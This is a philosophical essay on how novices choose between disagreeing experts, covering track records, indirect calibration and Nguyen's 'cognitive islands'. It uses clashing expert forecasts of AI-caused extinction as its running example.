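# Cognitive islands: experts whose success novices cannot check, and the case of AI catastrophe claims

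## The problem of choosing between experts without being one

People often have to decide whom to believe about subjects they have never studied. A patient hears two doctors recommend opposite treatments, or a juror hears two engineers give different causes for the same collapse. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, call this the novice/expert problem. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) traces it to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In most fields outsiders can check some results, such as whether patients recover or bridges stay up. But some fields may be cognitive islands, where outsiders can see no success in the field or in any field linked to it, so only people who are already experts there can tell its good experts from its bad ones.

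The dispute over whether AI could kill everyone may be an example of this problem. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable to him. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Three weeks later Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, does not worry about extinction and thinks Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is "deluded". Journalists call both Hinton and LeCun "godfathers" of AI, so that title does not help a novice choose between them.

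Adding more names does not settle the disagreement. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a meaningful risk that people will very soon lose control of AI irreversibly. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, puts the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero, according to Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration*. All four are making an AI catastrophe claim, meaning a claim that AI will, or will not, cause human extinction or mass death, or permanently end human control, with whatever probability the speaker attaches, including zero.

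A listener with no training in machine learning can understand both sides' claims but cannot check them, and the experts' exchanges give her little help. In October Huang complained that a prediction does not become scientific just because a scientist makes it. Hinton replied that nobody can accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed before, and he pointed out that Nvidia has a commercial interest in rapid AI development. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports both remarks. Hinton's first point counts against Huang's confidence, but it also counts against reading Hinton's own 10% estimate as precise.

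### Hardwig on blind trust, and Goldman's reply

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) begins by observing that he believes an enormous number of things for which he has no evidence himself, for instance that smoking causes lung cancer, or that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He could collect the evidence for some of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much evidence and life is too short.

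Hardwig asks what justifies a layman, B, in believing some proposition p on the word of an expert, A. His answer is that B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. B has not done the research and may lack the talent ever to do it. He cannot judge the quality of A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig still counts B's belief as rational, because otherwise people would become less rational as their society came to know more, which seems absurd. He also says that a layman who insists on thinking everything through for himself will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who defers.

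Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, from a series of experiments that cost perhaps $10 million. The team examined about 2.5 million pictures to find 47 events of the kind it wanted to measure. No single author could have run the experiment, and each is a layman about much of the paper. Many would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

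This becomes a problem when experts disagree. In Hardwig's view, B's reasons are reasons to think well of A, not evidence for p. If a second expert, C, has evidence against p, A's evidence counts against C's, but B's confidence in A adds nothing to the case for p. B can ask other people how good A is, but if their opinions are worth having, they are experts too, and B has only made the chain of dependence longer. Hardwig therefore grants that when experts disagree, the layman has no method for deciding and must suspend belief or, if he can't, settle the matter on a basis he admits is not rational. In a footnote, Hardwig allows that a layman who could rank the experts could defer to the best of them, though the best will sometimes disagree too.

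The word "blind" comes from a second paper by Hardwig, published in 1991. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014) reconstructs its argument. A person's knowledge is blind when it rests partly on reasons that she lacks but knows, or justifiably believes, that someone else has. Hardwig accepted this blindness because he thought the alternatives were worse. Either nobody knows anything in fields with too much evidence for one person to master, or people can know things while ignoring most of the best evidence. He set aside a third option, that only groups, never individuals, know such things.

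Goldman thinks this is too pessimistic. He agrees that a novice usually lacks the expert's reasons (R), but she may have different reasons (R\*) for thinking that the expert has good ones, or that one expert has better ones than a rival. In his example, you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and color of the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe him. Then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold, and you lose that reason even though you have learned nothing about the cars.

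The first half of Goldman's reply is very close to what Hardwig had written in 1985. Both accept that a novice can have good reasons to think an expert has good reasons, and Goldman objects partly to the word "blind", which suggests to him that the novice's trust cannot be rational. They disagree about the comparative half, where a novice must choose between experts who disagree. Hardwig saw no method for doing this, while Goldman thinks there sometimes is one, though he doesn't claim that it comes easily.

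Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, argues that Hardwig was wrong to say the layman has no evidence, because a good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe p is itself evidence for p. If so, B does have something to set against C. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, defend Hardwig with an argument Miller had made earlier. Scientists sometimes announce discoveries on defective evidence. A colleague who trusts such an announcement can have the same information about the speaker as one who trusts a sound announcement, yet only the second gains knowledge. So part of what justifies the belief must lie outside the believer's mind.

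Miller may well be right about knowledge, but Goldman asks for less. His novice wants a reason to give one expert more credence than another, and she can have that without any guarantee. Miller's argument does show that good and bad experts can look identical to her, though how often they do depends on what she can see.

Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that a person may accept what others tell her unless she has some reason against it. Goldman argues that this principle cannot settle a conflict between experts, because it gives the novice a provisional right to believe each of them, and she cannot believe both.

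### Experts, reputations and novices

Goldman defines an expert in a domain as someone who has many true beliefs about it and the skill to use them to answer new questions correctly. She must do better than the vast majority of people, and she must also meet some absolute standard, because having slightly fewer false beliefs than a thoroughly misinformed public does not make someone an expert. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not she is one. Grundmann shows in *Experts* that a person can have expertise without the reputation, as unrecognized geniuses do, or the reputation without the expertise, as some charlatans do.

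Goldman also separates a field's main questions from questions about the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. Someone who has mastered only the second kind is an expert in a weak sense. Two people might know every published argument about AI risk, and so both be experts in the weak sense, yet come to opposite conclusions about extinction. At most one of them could be largely right about the main questions, and so be an expert in the strong sense.

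Neither Hinton nor LeCun may be an expert on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A domain can have famous authorities and no real experts. Grundmann's example is the phrenologist Franz Gall, who was never an expert on personality, because nobody can read personality from the shape of a skull. Expertise is also specific to a domain, and skill at building neural networks may be different from skill at foreseeing what they will do to humanity. A prize for building them does not show that the winner can foresee their effects, which applies equally to Hinton's warnings and LeCun's reassurances.

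Grundmann and Hardwig object to the truth-based definition of an expert. Grundmann imagines Max, who cannot do advanced mathematics but always gets the right answer from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max can produce far more mathematical truths than most people, but he is not a mathematician. Grundmann prefers to define experts by the evidence they have and their skill in reasoning from it. Hardwig argues that if expertise requires true views, even the experts often cannot say who the experts are, so he ties expertise to sustained and relevant inquiry instead. A novice can sometimes find out who has spent decades on a subject, but both godfathers meet that standard, so it does not help her choose between them. Goldman's truth-based standard would help if she could tell who met it, but she cannot.

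Goldman defines a novice as someone who either has no opinions in a domain or has none that she feels entitled to rely on when judging its experts. A person can be an expert in one domain and a novice in another. A novice might be able to learn enough to judge the experts herself, but Goldman assumes that time, cost or ability prevents her from doing so before she has to make up her mind.

This separates the novice's problem from the one experts face when they judge each other. A scientist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with her own views of the subject, and can then rely on the judgement of people who pass that check. LeCun can draw on his own opinions about AI when he calls Amodei deluded, but a novice who repeats the verdict has only LeCun's word for it.

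Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime and has no views about who did it, but he can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. So it is at least possible to judge a source without judging what the source says.

A novice's ability to choose between experts depends largely on which of their statements she can check. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if she cannot tell from her current position whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether it would happen, but on the day itself anybody in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. A statement can also be esoteric when its wording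 is plain. Everyone understands the sentence "AI will kill all humans within a decade", but today it is esoteric for all novices.

### Five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts who disagree. Each is a lay test, a sign she can use to judge an expert's trustworthiness without judging the subject matter.

- **Arguments.** She can watch the experts debate and notice who answers objections and who leaves them standing.
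- **Agreement.** She can find out how many other experts take each side, which tells her something so long as they did not all copy their opinion from the same person.
- **Appraisals and credentials.** She can look at what people who know the field think of each expert, and at the degrees and posts they have given them.
- **Interests and biases.** She can ask what each expert stands to gain from being believed, as Hinton did about Huang.
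- **Track record.** She can compare an expert's past answers with outcomes that she can see for herself.

Goldman says that track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. With a track record, she can compare an expert's answers with the outcomes. To judge who is right from the other sources, she has to assume that the better debater knows more, that the experts she is counting are reliable, that whoever awarded the credentials was competent, or that the expert with nothing to gain also has the facts.

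A track record also supports some of the other tests. Goldman argues that once a novice has verified a few experts this way, she can reasonably extend some trust to the people they trained or vouch for, and then numbers and credentials begin to carry weight. But a juror cannot research the past performance of the witnesses in front of him, and Goldman thinks novices will only occasionally know the records of the experts who are disputing a question. He calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

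His cautious optimism still depends on track records being available, at least in principle and in some cases. Neither side of the argument about AI catastrophe has a track record on its central claim. If no neighboring field can supply a substitute, how useful are the other four tests?

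## How an expert's success becomes visible to a novice

Goldman ranks track records above the other lay tests, but he also sees a puzzle in them. To score an expert's past answers, a novice has to know which were right, and it is unclear how she could, since she has no opinions in the field that she can rely on. She might score only the statements she can check for herself, but those would not seem to need an expert.

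Goldman argues that novices may be unable to check an expert's statement when it is made (it is esoteric) but able to check it later (it becomes exoteric). In his example, an astronomer predicts in 2000 that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Novices there will be able to check the prediction on that day. If her predictions keep coming true, and ordinary people could not have made them at the time, novices can infer that she has some way of knowing that they lack. They can see that her method works without understanding it, and they remain novices in astronomy.

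The predicted eclipse won't happen. A solar eclipse can happen only at new moon, and counting lunar months forward puts the Moon close to full on that date, so Goldman presumably invented it. This doesn't weaken his argument, because anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see that the Sun is still shining, and a visibly failed prediction belongs in an expert's record as much as a successful one.

His other cases involve repair. Most novices couldn't name the treatment that will fix a broken air conditioner or cure a sick patient, but when an expert names one, they can watch her apply it and see what happens. Goldman adds that the machine or patient has to recover faster than it would have without treatment. This matters more for patients, because most colds clear up untreated, while air conditioners rarely fix themselves. So a novice can't judge a doctor by her patients' recoveries from colds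 without knowing how quickly untreated people recover.

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, accepts the spirit of this account but makes two changes. Nguyen says a forecast of rain tomorrow is not esoteric when the forecaster makes it, because the only obstacle is that nobody can verify it yet. Goldman could reply that he already counts a statement as esoteric if a novice understands it but can't assess it. Still, the rain forecast differs from the eclipse. Astronomers can calculate now whether the eclipse will happen and check one another's working, so only novices have to wait to find out, whereas no meteorologist can settle whether it will rain tomorrow until tomorrow comes.

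Nguyen also points out that some tests involve no statements. If someone claims to be an expert axe-thrower, you can hand him an axe and point at a distant target. Goldman leaves such people out because he is interested in experts who know truths rather than those who can do things. Nguyen wants to include them, partly because moral expertise may be more of a skill than a store of facts. A mechanic passes both kinds of test. If a car wouldn't start this morning and now it does, the driver has seen a demonstration, even if the mechanic never told her what was wrong.

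### Why the number of possible answers matters

A right answer counts in an expert's favor only if someone without expertise would probably have missed it. Goldman observes that many questions experts answer have a huge number of possible answers. A doctor has to choose among tens of thousands of medicines. The engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon had to find a sequence of steps that worked among indefinitely many that might have failed. Guessing would almost never succeed in either case.

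Goldman gives no numbers, but the arithmetic is short. Take the probability of a run of right answers from an expert and divide it by the probability of the same run from a guesser. The result is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the run should multiply a novice's odds that she is dealing with an expert. If the expert is right with probability q, and the guesser picks at random among k options, then after n right answers in a row the ratio is

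(q ÷ 1/k)ⁿ = (qk)ⁿ

An expert who is right 80% of the time has a 51.2% chance (0.8³) of answering three questions in a row correctly. Someone guessing among ten options each time has a 0.1% chance, so the expert is 512 times as likely to succeed. On yes/no questions the guesser has a 12.5% chance, and the expert is only about 4 times as likely to succeed. A novice who starts with even odds that someone is an expert rather than a guesser should, after seeing three correct answers, favor "expert" by 512 to 1 for the ten-option questions but only about 4 to 1 for the yes/no questions.

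The expert also gets one question in five wrong. A wrong answer to a yes/no question multiplies the novice's odds by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, which cancels nearly two right answers. At that error rate, reaching odds of 512 to 1 takes on average about five ten-option questions or more than thirty yes/no questions.

The possible answers to a real question are seldom equally likely, so counting them can mislead a novice about how impressive a correct answer is. Five parties may contest a parliamentary seat that one of them has held for fifty years, and anyone who names that party will usually be right. The novice should instead ask how often someone with no special knowledge would have given the same answers as the expert.

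### From a few tested experts to a whole profession

A novice can test only a few people this way, so Goldman extends some trust to people trained or vouched for by proven experts. He concedes in a footnote that some experts teach better or set stricter standards for credentials than others, so it helps to know something about the training program.

I would not treat vouching and training as equally safe.

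A novice who has watched a surgeon's patients recover has tested the surgeon's skill at operating, but not her ability to judge other surgeons. The two abilities often go together, but a person can have one without the other.

In Nguyen's example of aeronautical engineering, a novice can have reason to trust an engineer without knowing her individual record. Nguyen can barely understand what an aeronautical engineer says about airplanes, let alone check it. But planes rarely crash, and that is a reason to trust the discipline's own standards. A licence from the professional association, or papers accepted by reviewers in the field, is therefore evidence of an engineer's expertise even if no outsider has seen any of her own work succeed. A field without visible successes of its own can sometimes gain credibility from a field that relies on it, as particle physics does from working nuclear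 reactors.

This collective test is less useful when experts disagree. Safe planes are evidence that licensed engineers are generally good at designing them, but they don't help a novice tell which of two licensed engineers is right about a new kind of wing. They help even less in judging either engineer's predictions about aviation's effect on the world.

### How a record can mislead

A novice who hears of someone with a perfect record should ask how that person came to her attention. Suppose that among 1,000 candidates, one is the expert who is right 80% of the time and 999 are guessing, and each answers three ten-option questions. The expert gets all three right about half the time, and the guessers together produce one perfect score on average. A candidate with a perfect score therefore has only about a one in three chance of being the expert. The expert is still 512 times as likely as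 any one guesser to get a perfect score, but the novice's odds began at 1 to 999. A candidate who also gets three more questions right has odds of about 260 to 1 of being the expert.

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that finance is full of people who have succeeded by chance. These people tend to mistake their luck for skill, so they will not tell a novice that they were lucky.

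Two experts' track records are comparable only if the questions they answered were about equally hard. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) examined weather forecasters' predictions of temperature and precipitation. The forecasters were highly accurate and mostly agreed with one another, and the differences between the two tasks were much greater than the differences between forecasters. A forecaster's good score may therefore reflect the predictability of the weather more than her talent. Conversely, the philosopher Alice Huang notes in *Track Records* that a top scientist who cares only about extremely difficult problems may have a worse record than her abilities deserve.

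A novice can also be misled when nobody mentions a forecaster's misses. Suppose someone makes ten yes/no forecasts and gets five right, which is no better than chance, and her admirers repeat three of the hits. A novice who starts with even odds that she is an expert, and hears only about those three, will raise the odds to about 4 to 1. If the novice saw all ten results, the odds would be about 9 to 1 against. Experts can also distort their records without meaning to. Alice Huang points out that they publish only a fraction of what they believe, and may prefer to share controversial opinions because settled ones attract less interest.

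A track record can also come from the wrong period or subject. A mechanic who has repaired carburetors well for thirty years has not shown that he can fix an electric car. Children already make some allowance for this. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reviews experiments in which preschoolers watched two people name familiar objects and then preferred the accurate one as a source of new names. They also distinguished people who were right on their own from those who were right with help. They did not freely generalize a person's expertise from one domain to another, although they did generalize incompetence.

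Kahneman and Klein seem wise to be cautious about expertise. They think that most professionals are good at some of their tasks and bad at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters do better with routine temperature and rain than with hail. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a firm will do well commercially but have no skill at telling whether its shares are underpriced. Both the professionals and the people watching them have trouble seeing which tasks the skill covers. Someone who has forecast AI progress accurately has a record on a related topic, and how much weight that record deserves when they predict catastrophe is a separate question.

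Many of these faults arise because nobody designed the record. An organizer can avoid several of them by giving every candidate the same questions and keeping all the answers. In the scheme Cooke (2013) sets out in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, experts answer calibration questions from their own field, and those who do well get more weight when the organizer combines their judgements. Goldman's juror could use similar test results. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) describes two forensic experts who make the same statement but performed very differently in earlier validation tests. A juror who has the results can tell the two apart despite the identical wording. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) show theoretically that prediction-based contracts can distinguish experts from non-experts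 when expertise is the ability to acquire information rather than initial knowledge. Calibration questions, however, help only if someone eventually learns the answers.

### A simulation of choosing experts by their records

Alice Huang built a computer model to test whether a complete and correctly scored record, open to everyone, would solve the problem. Her agents are scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, with six possible answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In each round every scientist tosses the coin once and updates her beliefs. Some update more erratically than others. They also differ in how much they rely on their own tosses rather than other people's opinions, and in how selectively they consult others. The most selective listen only to the top 5% by track record, and the least selective to the top half. All of them hear one another's conclusions but not the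 tosses behind them.

A scientist's track record is her average score for predicting tosses, where a perfect prediction scores 1. If she gives heads a 30% chance, she scores 0.51 when the coin lands heads and 0.91 when it lands tails. Everyone can see everyone else's record at all times.

Huang compared this model with a baseline in which the scientists rank one another by track record but form their beliefs alone. Over 600 runs of 100 rounds, the scientists who listened to the best performers ended up less accurate, on average, than the ones who ignored them. In the baseline, the scientists at the center of the network of trust soon tended to have the most accurate beliefs, but this was much less true when scientists acted on that trust.

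In her explanation, some scientists have good records by chance in the early rounds, others adopt their opinions, and the errors spread. Longer records do little to correct this, because by then the scientists' opinions are so close together that records hardly show whose is more accurate. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time and two scientists put the figure at 70% and 72%, the second scores worse by an average of 0.0004 per toss, while whether a single toss lands heads or tails changes either score by about 0.4.

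Huang tried two remedies. When the scientists waited until round 51 before consulting anyone, accuracy improved greatly, and the link between recognition and accuracy jumped to the baseline level, although it weakened again as opinions converged. When half of the scientists chose their informants at random, both accuracy and recognition improved on the original model, but accuracy rose much less than with waiting, because some scientists were listening to people who were bad at the task. Neither remedy is easy to apply, because experiments can be too expensive to repeat fifty times and scientists don't have much reason to volunteer to consult less successful peers.

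The model leaves out most of what makes science difficult, and it includes no complete novices, so it doesn't show that a patient should ignore her doctor's record. Huang describes a model by Bruner and Holman (2022) with more encouraging results, in which agents slowly learn whom to consult and the unreliable ones end up consulting the reliable ones. She thinks real science probably falls between the two models. Her result still weakens Goldman's plan for extending trust from proven experts to the people they vouch for. A novice who follows the most acclaimed scientist is relying on scientists' ability to recognize one another, and early luck can damage that ability even when every record is public.

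### Experts need feedback too

A missing record may be a problem for the expert as well as the novice. People acquire many skills by finding out whether they were right. If practitioners never find out, years of practice may teach them very little, and the field may have no real experts for a novice to identify.

The psychologist James Shanteau argued in *Competence in experts* (1992) that researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts on things that stay constant, such as physicists. As Kahneman and Klein report, his review found expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, among others. It found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical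 psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. The professions that did well tended to have predictable outcomes and good feedback.

Kahneman studied the errors of experts and Klein admired their successes, so they expected to disagree when they worked together. Instead they settled on two conditions for intuitive skill. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Klein gives the example of nurses who could detect infections in newborn babies before the blood tests came back positive. Sick babies show signs, and the nurses had seen many cases. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the second condition depends on the first, because experience can provide accurate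 feedback only if the task is predictable.

As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were close to worthless, but he still felt sure about each new candidate. A novice therefore can't rely on an expert's confidence in place of a track record.

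Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson, and then even a good record is misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who was often right about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease he predicted. Goldman's novice would have taken him for an expert, since his predictions were esoteric when he made them and kept coming true.

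Expertise may help least with long-range forecasts. In a study by Philip Tetlock (2005), which Kahneman and Klein discuss, highly educated political experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at predicting political events many years ahead. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, because they think large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast and feedback on long-term judgements is delayed, sparse and ambiguous.

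A novice who finds no track record should therefore ask whether the experts themselves learn when they are wrong. Mathematicians do, and Shanteau lists them among the experts who perform well, even though few outsiders can follow a proof. AI researchers find out quickly whether a new network performs a task, but none of them has learned the outcome of a forecast about human extinction. That applies to Jensen Huang's forecast of zero as well as to Hinton's 10%.

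Some forecasts of this kind may still be useful. Kahneman and Klein are writing about intuition, but people can also reason their way to answers they have had no practice in giving. Astronomers can say where the Moon will be in 2130 because their theory has passed many earlier tests. Anyone who claims to know how AI will turn out needs a theory with a similar history, and Hinton's remark that nobody can accurately calculate the risk suggests that he doesn't think there is one.

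## Two conditions that make a domain a cognitive island

Mathematicians find out when a proof fails, but an outsider can't tell by looking at it. Nguyen says that, as a non-expert, he can't distinguish a good proof in number theory from machine-made garbage. He calls a domain subtle if people without expertise in it can't recognize any of its successes. A domain is obvious if the average adult can recognize some of them, whether they belong to one expert or to the whole profession.

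A domain is a cognitive island if it is both subtle, meaning that novices can't tell whether its experts succeed, and isolated, meaning that no obvious domain, where novices can tell, depends on it. Neither property is enough alone. Axe-throwing is isolated, but anyone can see whether the axe hit the target. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Free jazz criticism may be both subtle and isolated, because outsiders can't tell whether a critic is right and no obvious domain depends on his reviews.

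Outsiders to a subtle domain can struggle to know whom to trust for several reasons. Individual frauds may be common, as they are among spiritual gurus. Critics may claim that the whole field is a fraud, as some say of wine appreciation because the average drinker supposedly can't tell fine wine from cheap. And when the real experts disagree, an outsider has to decide which of them to trust more. If the domain is linked to an obvious one, she can use the obvious one to get some help in judging the experts.

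### What visible success can vouch for

Nguyen takes the idea of such help from Philip Kitcher, who calls it indirect calibration in *The Advancement of Science* (1993). A novice sees that reactors produce power and that nuclear bombs explode, so she has reason to trust nuclear engineers. Because the engineers trust and use the work of particle physicists, she also has reason to trust the physicists, although she can't assess anything they say.

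At this point she gains trust in the field as a whole. As with aeronautical engineering, that trust extends to the field's licences and its rankings of its own members, so she has some reason to listen to a physicist whom other physicists rate highly. Trust in the field has to come before trust in its rankings, because any group can rank its members. Nguyen's *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy* gives the example of Scientology, which licenses its own experts.

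People in the obvious domain must also rely on the subtle one, and their success must be partly due to it. Astrologers use astronomers' accurate tables of the planets, but that gives nobody a reason to trust a horoscope, because astrology relies on astronomy and not the reverse. A builder who asks an astrologer for a lucky day to start work does rely on astrology, but his house standing for a century would be no evidence for it, because the house would have stood whichever day he chose. So a novice needs some reason to think that the reactor would have failed if the physicists had been wrong.

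In Nguyen's example, the connection between a working reactor and the theory of quarks is looser than it looks. A team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi ran the first reactor in 1942, and physicists did not propose quarks until 1964, so a working reactor must depend on older nuclear physics rather than on quark theory. The reactor is still evidence that physicists have good methods and train one another well, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular theory they have proposed since.

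Trust also gets weaker as the chain gets longer. If a novice is 90% sure of each of three independent links between a visible success and the field she wants to judge, the chance that they all hold is about 73% (0.9³). *Do We See Through a Social Microscope?* (Allchin, 1999) discusses the same problem among scientists, who often judge a colleague's report by his reputation, and his reputation by the laboratory that trained him. One failed link can undermine everything after it. Allchin's remedy is to look for separate lines of evidence. Biologists believe what they see through a microscope partly because instruments that work on different physical principles show them the same structures. If the novice had two independent chains of three such links, the chance that at least one holds would be about 93%.

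The same links can also give outsiders reason to distrust a field. Nguyen imagines a field called theoretical Jungian macroeconomics, with its own departments and a journal. An outsider who trusted it at first might stop if she noticed that all the fields that draw on it were starting to fail visibly. The failure of one such field would be much weaker evidence, because that field's own experts might have made the mistake.

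### Testing the candidates

Nguyen's most likely candidates for cognitive islands are morality and aesthetics, and he thinks one might suspect that philosophy and perhaps macroeconomics are islands too. He doesn't try to prove that any of these is an island, and he allows that there may be no perfect islands.

Morality seems subtle because a good moral adviser produces good advice, and someone with bad moral judgement won't recognize it as good. By contrast, a patient who knows no medicine can tell that she has recovered. Michael Cholbi argues on similar grounds that the people who need moral advice are unable to find a good adviser. But Nguyen defines an obvious domain by what the average adult can recognize, and he also says that almost everybody claims some moral expertise. If average adults can recognize that a massacre was wrong, they can tell that an adviser who recommended it gave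 bad advice. Flagrant cases may therefore be obvious, but that doesn't help much with disputed questions such as euthanasia, which are the ones people take to advisers.

Morality also looks isolated, since Nguyen can't find a non-moral domain that depends on moral results. Trade depends on people keeping their promises, and outsiders can see it break down when they don't. This shows that promise-keeping is useful, but a useful rule can still be wrong. Slave plantations were profitable, so commercial success evidently doesn't require the right answers to moral questions.

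**Aesthetics** has some obvious parts. Most listeners can hear a pianist stumble, and most viewers can see whether a portrait resembles its sitter. It is harder for them to judge whether the music or the portrait is any good, and an outsider to free jazz may suspect that the whole genre is a sham. A record company might rely on a critic's taste, which would seem to link aesthetics to the obvious domain of sales, but sales measure popularity, and the critic may say that the best albums sell badly. Novices can still run a limited test by serving a wine taster the same wine twice in unmarked glasses and comparing his two scores. If the scores are far apart, they have reason to doubt him, but matching scores show only that he is consistent.

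Philosophy is a mixed case. People without training often can't tell a deep argument from an obscure one, and few other fields depend on the latest theory of free will. Formal logic is an exception, because computer scientists rely on it and their programs visibly work. That success is evidence that the logicians are reliable, but not that other philosophers are.

Macroeconomics is the hardest domain to classify. Nguyen lists economics among the domains that non-experts can partly test, but elsewhere suggests that macroeconomics may be an island. Both descriptions fit, because some macroeconomic claims are easier to check than others. Anyone can compare a forecast of next year's unemployment with the published figure, but an explanation of why unemployment rose is much harder to check because nobody can rerun the year with a different policy.

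The 2008 financial crisis was highly visible, but it did not settle which economists to trust. The entry on the crisis in Econlib, an online economics library, argues that nobody will ever prove what caused it, any more than what caused the First World War. A visible crash also does not identify the best forecasters if many people were predicting different disasters. *Out of the box and into the boot camp*, a review of a book by the journalist Gillian Tett, contrasts a lone Cassandra whom everybody ignored with "a cacophony of rival Cassandras". It also repeats the economist Paul Samuelson's joke that the stock market had predicted nine of the previous five recessions.

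A domain can also stop being a candidate for a cognitive island. Number theory had few practical uses for most of its history, but since the 1970s cryptographers have used it to scramble messages. A user can see that her message comes out readable at the other end, which it wouldn't if the theorem behind the method were false. Number theory is therefore no longer isolated, though its proofs are as subtle as ever.

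### Is every academic discipline subtle?

The philosopher Elijah Millgram goes much further than Nguyen. In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), he argues that specialists in different fields have become unable to judge one another's arguments, because each field has its own jargon and its own standards for a good argument. According to Nguyen, Millgram's view implies that every academic discipline is at least subtle, because only its members can apply its standards.

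Millgram cites university hiring as evidence. Even an intelligent dean with plenty at stake can't tell whether a candidate's work in an unfamiliar field is legitimate, so she depends on the department's recommendation when she approves a new professor. The department often doesn't judge the work directly either. Its members may count the candidate's peer-reviewed papers, which leaves the judgement to reviewers in a narrower specialty.

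This is good evidence that outsiders can't rank individual scholars. It's weaker evidence that the disciplines are subtle in Nguyen's sense, because a dean who can't follow a paper on wing design can still see that planes fly. She needs engineers to apply their standards, but not to tell her that the standards work. Hiring committees may also count papers because it is quicker than reading them, in which case the practice is weak evidence of what the members could judge if they tried.

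Millgram worries most about practical arguments that pass through several fields, such as a decision about reactor shielding that goes from particle physics through chemistry to nuclear engineering. Nobody understands every step, so nobody is well placed to notice a mistake. Nguyen also replies that these arguments end in something practical, and outsiders can often see whether it works. Indirect calibration is therefore possible in the fields that worry Millgram. I think this answers the claim that outsiders have no reason to trust such fields, although Millgram is still right that outsiders may not be able to tell which field caused a visible failure.

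Millgram also suggests that the difficulty outsiders had in checking high-end finance best explains the mortgage crash. There are other possible explanations, such as bad incentives. Finance was not a perfect island, because outsiders could see the crash itself. But they saw it too late to help people who had already bought the securities.

### Cognitive swamps

Obviousness comes in degrees. Anyone can see where an axe lands, but checking an accountant's work may take some algebra, which many but not all people know. Isolation also comes in degrees, because a domain's links to an obvious domain may be few, long or hard to follow. Nguyen suggests calling a near-island such as high finance a "cognitive swamp", where tests and links exist but are so difficult or obscure that for a time the domain works much like an island.

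A claim that outsiders cannot check can become checkable later, as happened with one from the 2008 financial crisis. That year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, took on a portfolio of assets called Maiden Lane when it helped to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns. The Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, told a Senate committee on April 3 that the assets were investment grade, meaning that rating agencies considered them fairly safe. Outsiders could not check this because they could not see what was in the portfolio. Bloomberg later forced the Fed to disclose the contents, which showed that some of the securities had already lost that grade when Bernanke spoke (Econlib 2015).

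The statement was esoteric for the public in 2008 and became exoteric with the disclosure, much as Goldman's eclipse prediction does when the day arrives. The obstacle was secrecy, which a court or regulator can sometimes remove, but neither could have made free jazz easier to judge. The disclosure also left some questions open. Senator Sherrod Brown said that the Fed had either failed to understand the assets or tried to hide their weakness, and he could not tell which from the list of securities.

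### Why climate science is not an island

Climate science is not a cognitive island just because nobody can yet check its claims about the year 2100. The models that produce those claims also project temperatures for the years in between, and some of the models are old enough that people can check their projections for years that have already passed.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues searched the literature for early papers that projected both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels. This was a better way to assemble a record than starting with the famous successes. They found 14 projections in 11 papers, the oldest from 1970, and added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. They compared all 17 with measured global temperatures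 up to 2017. They left a 2007 projection out of the main analysis because ten years was too short to distinguish a good projection from a bad one.

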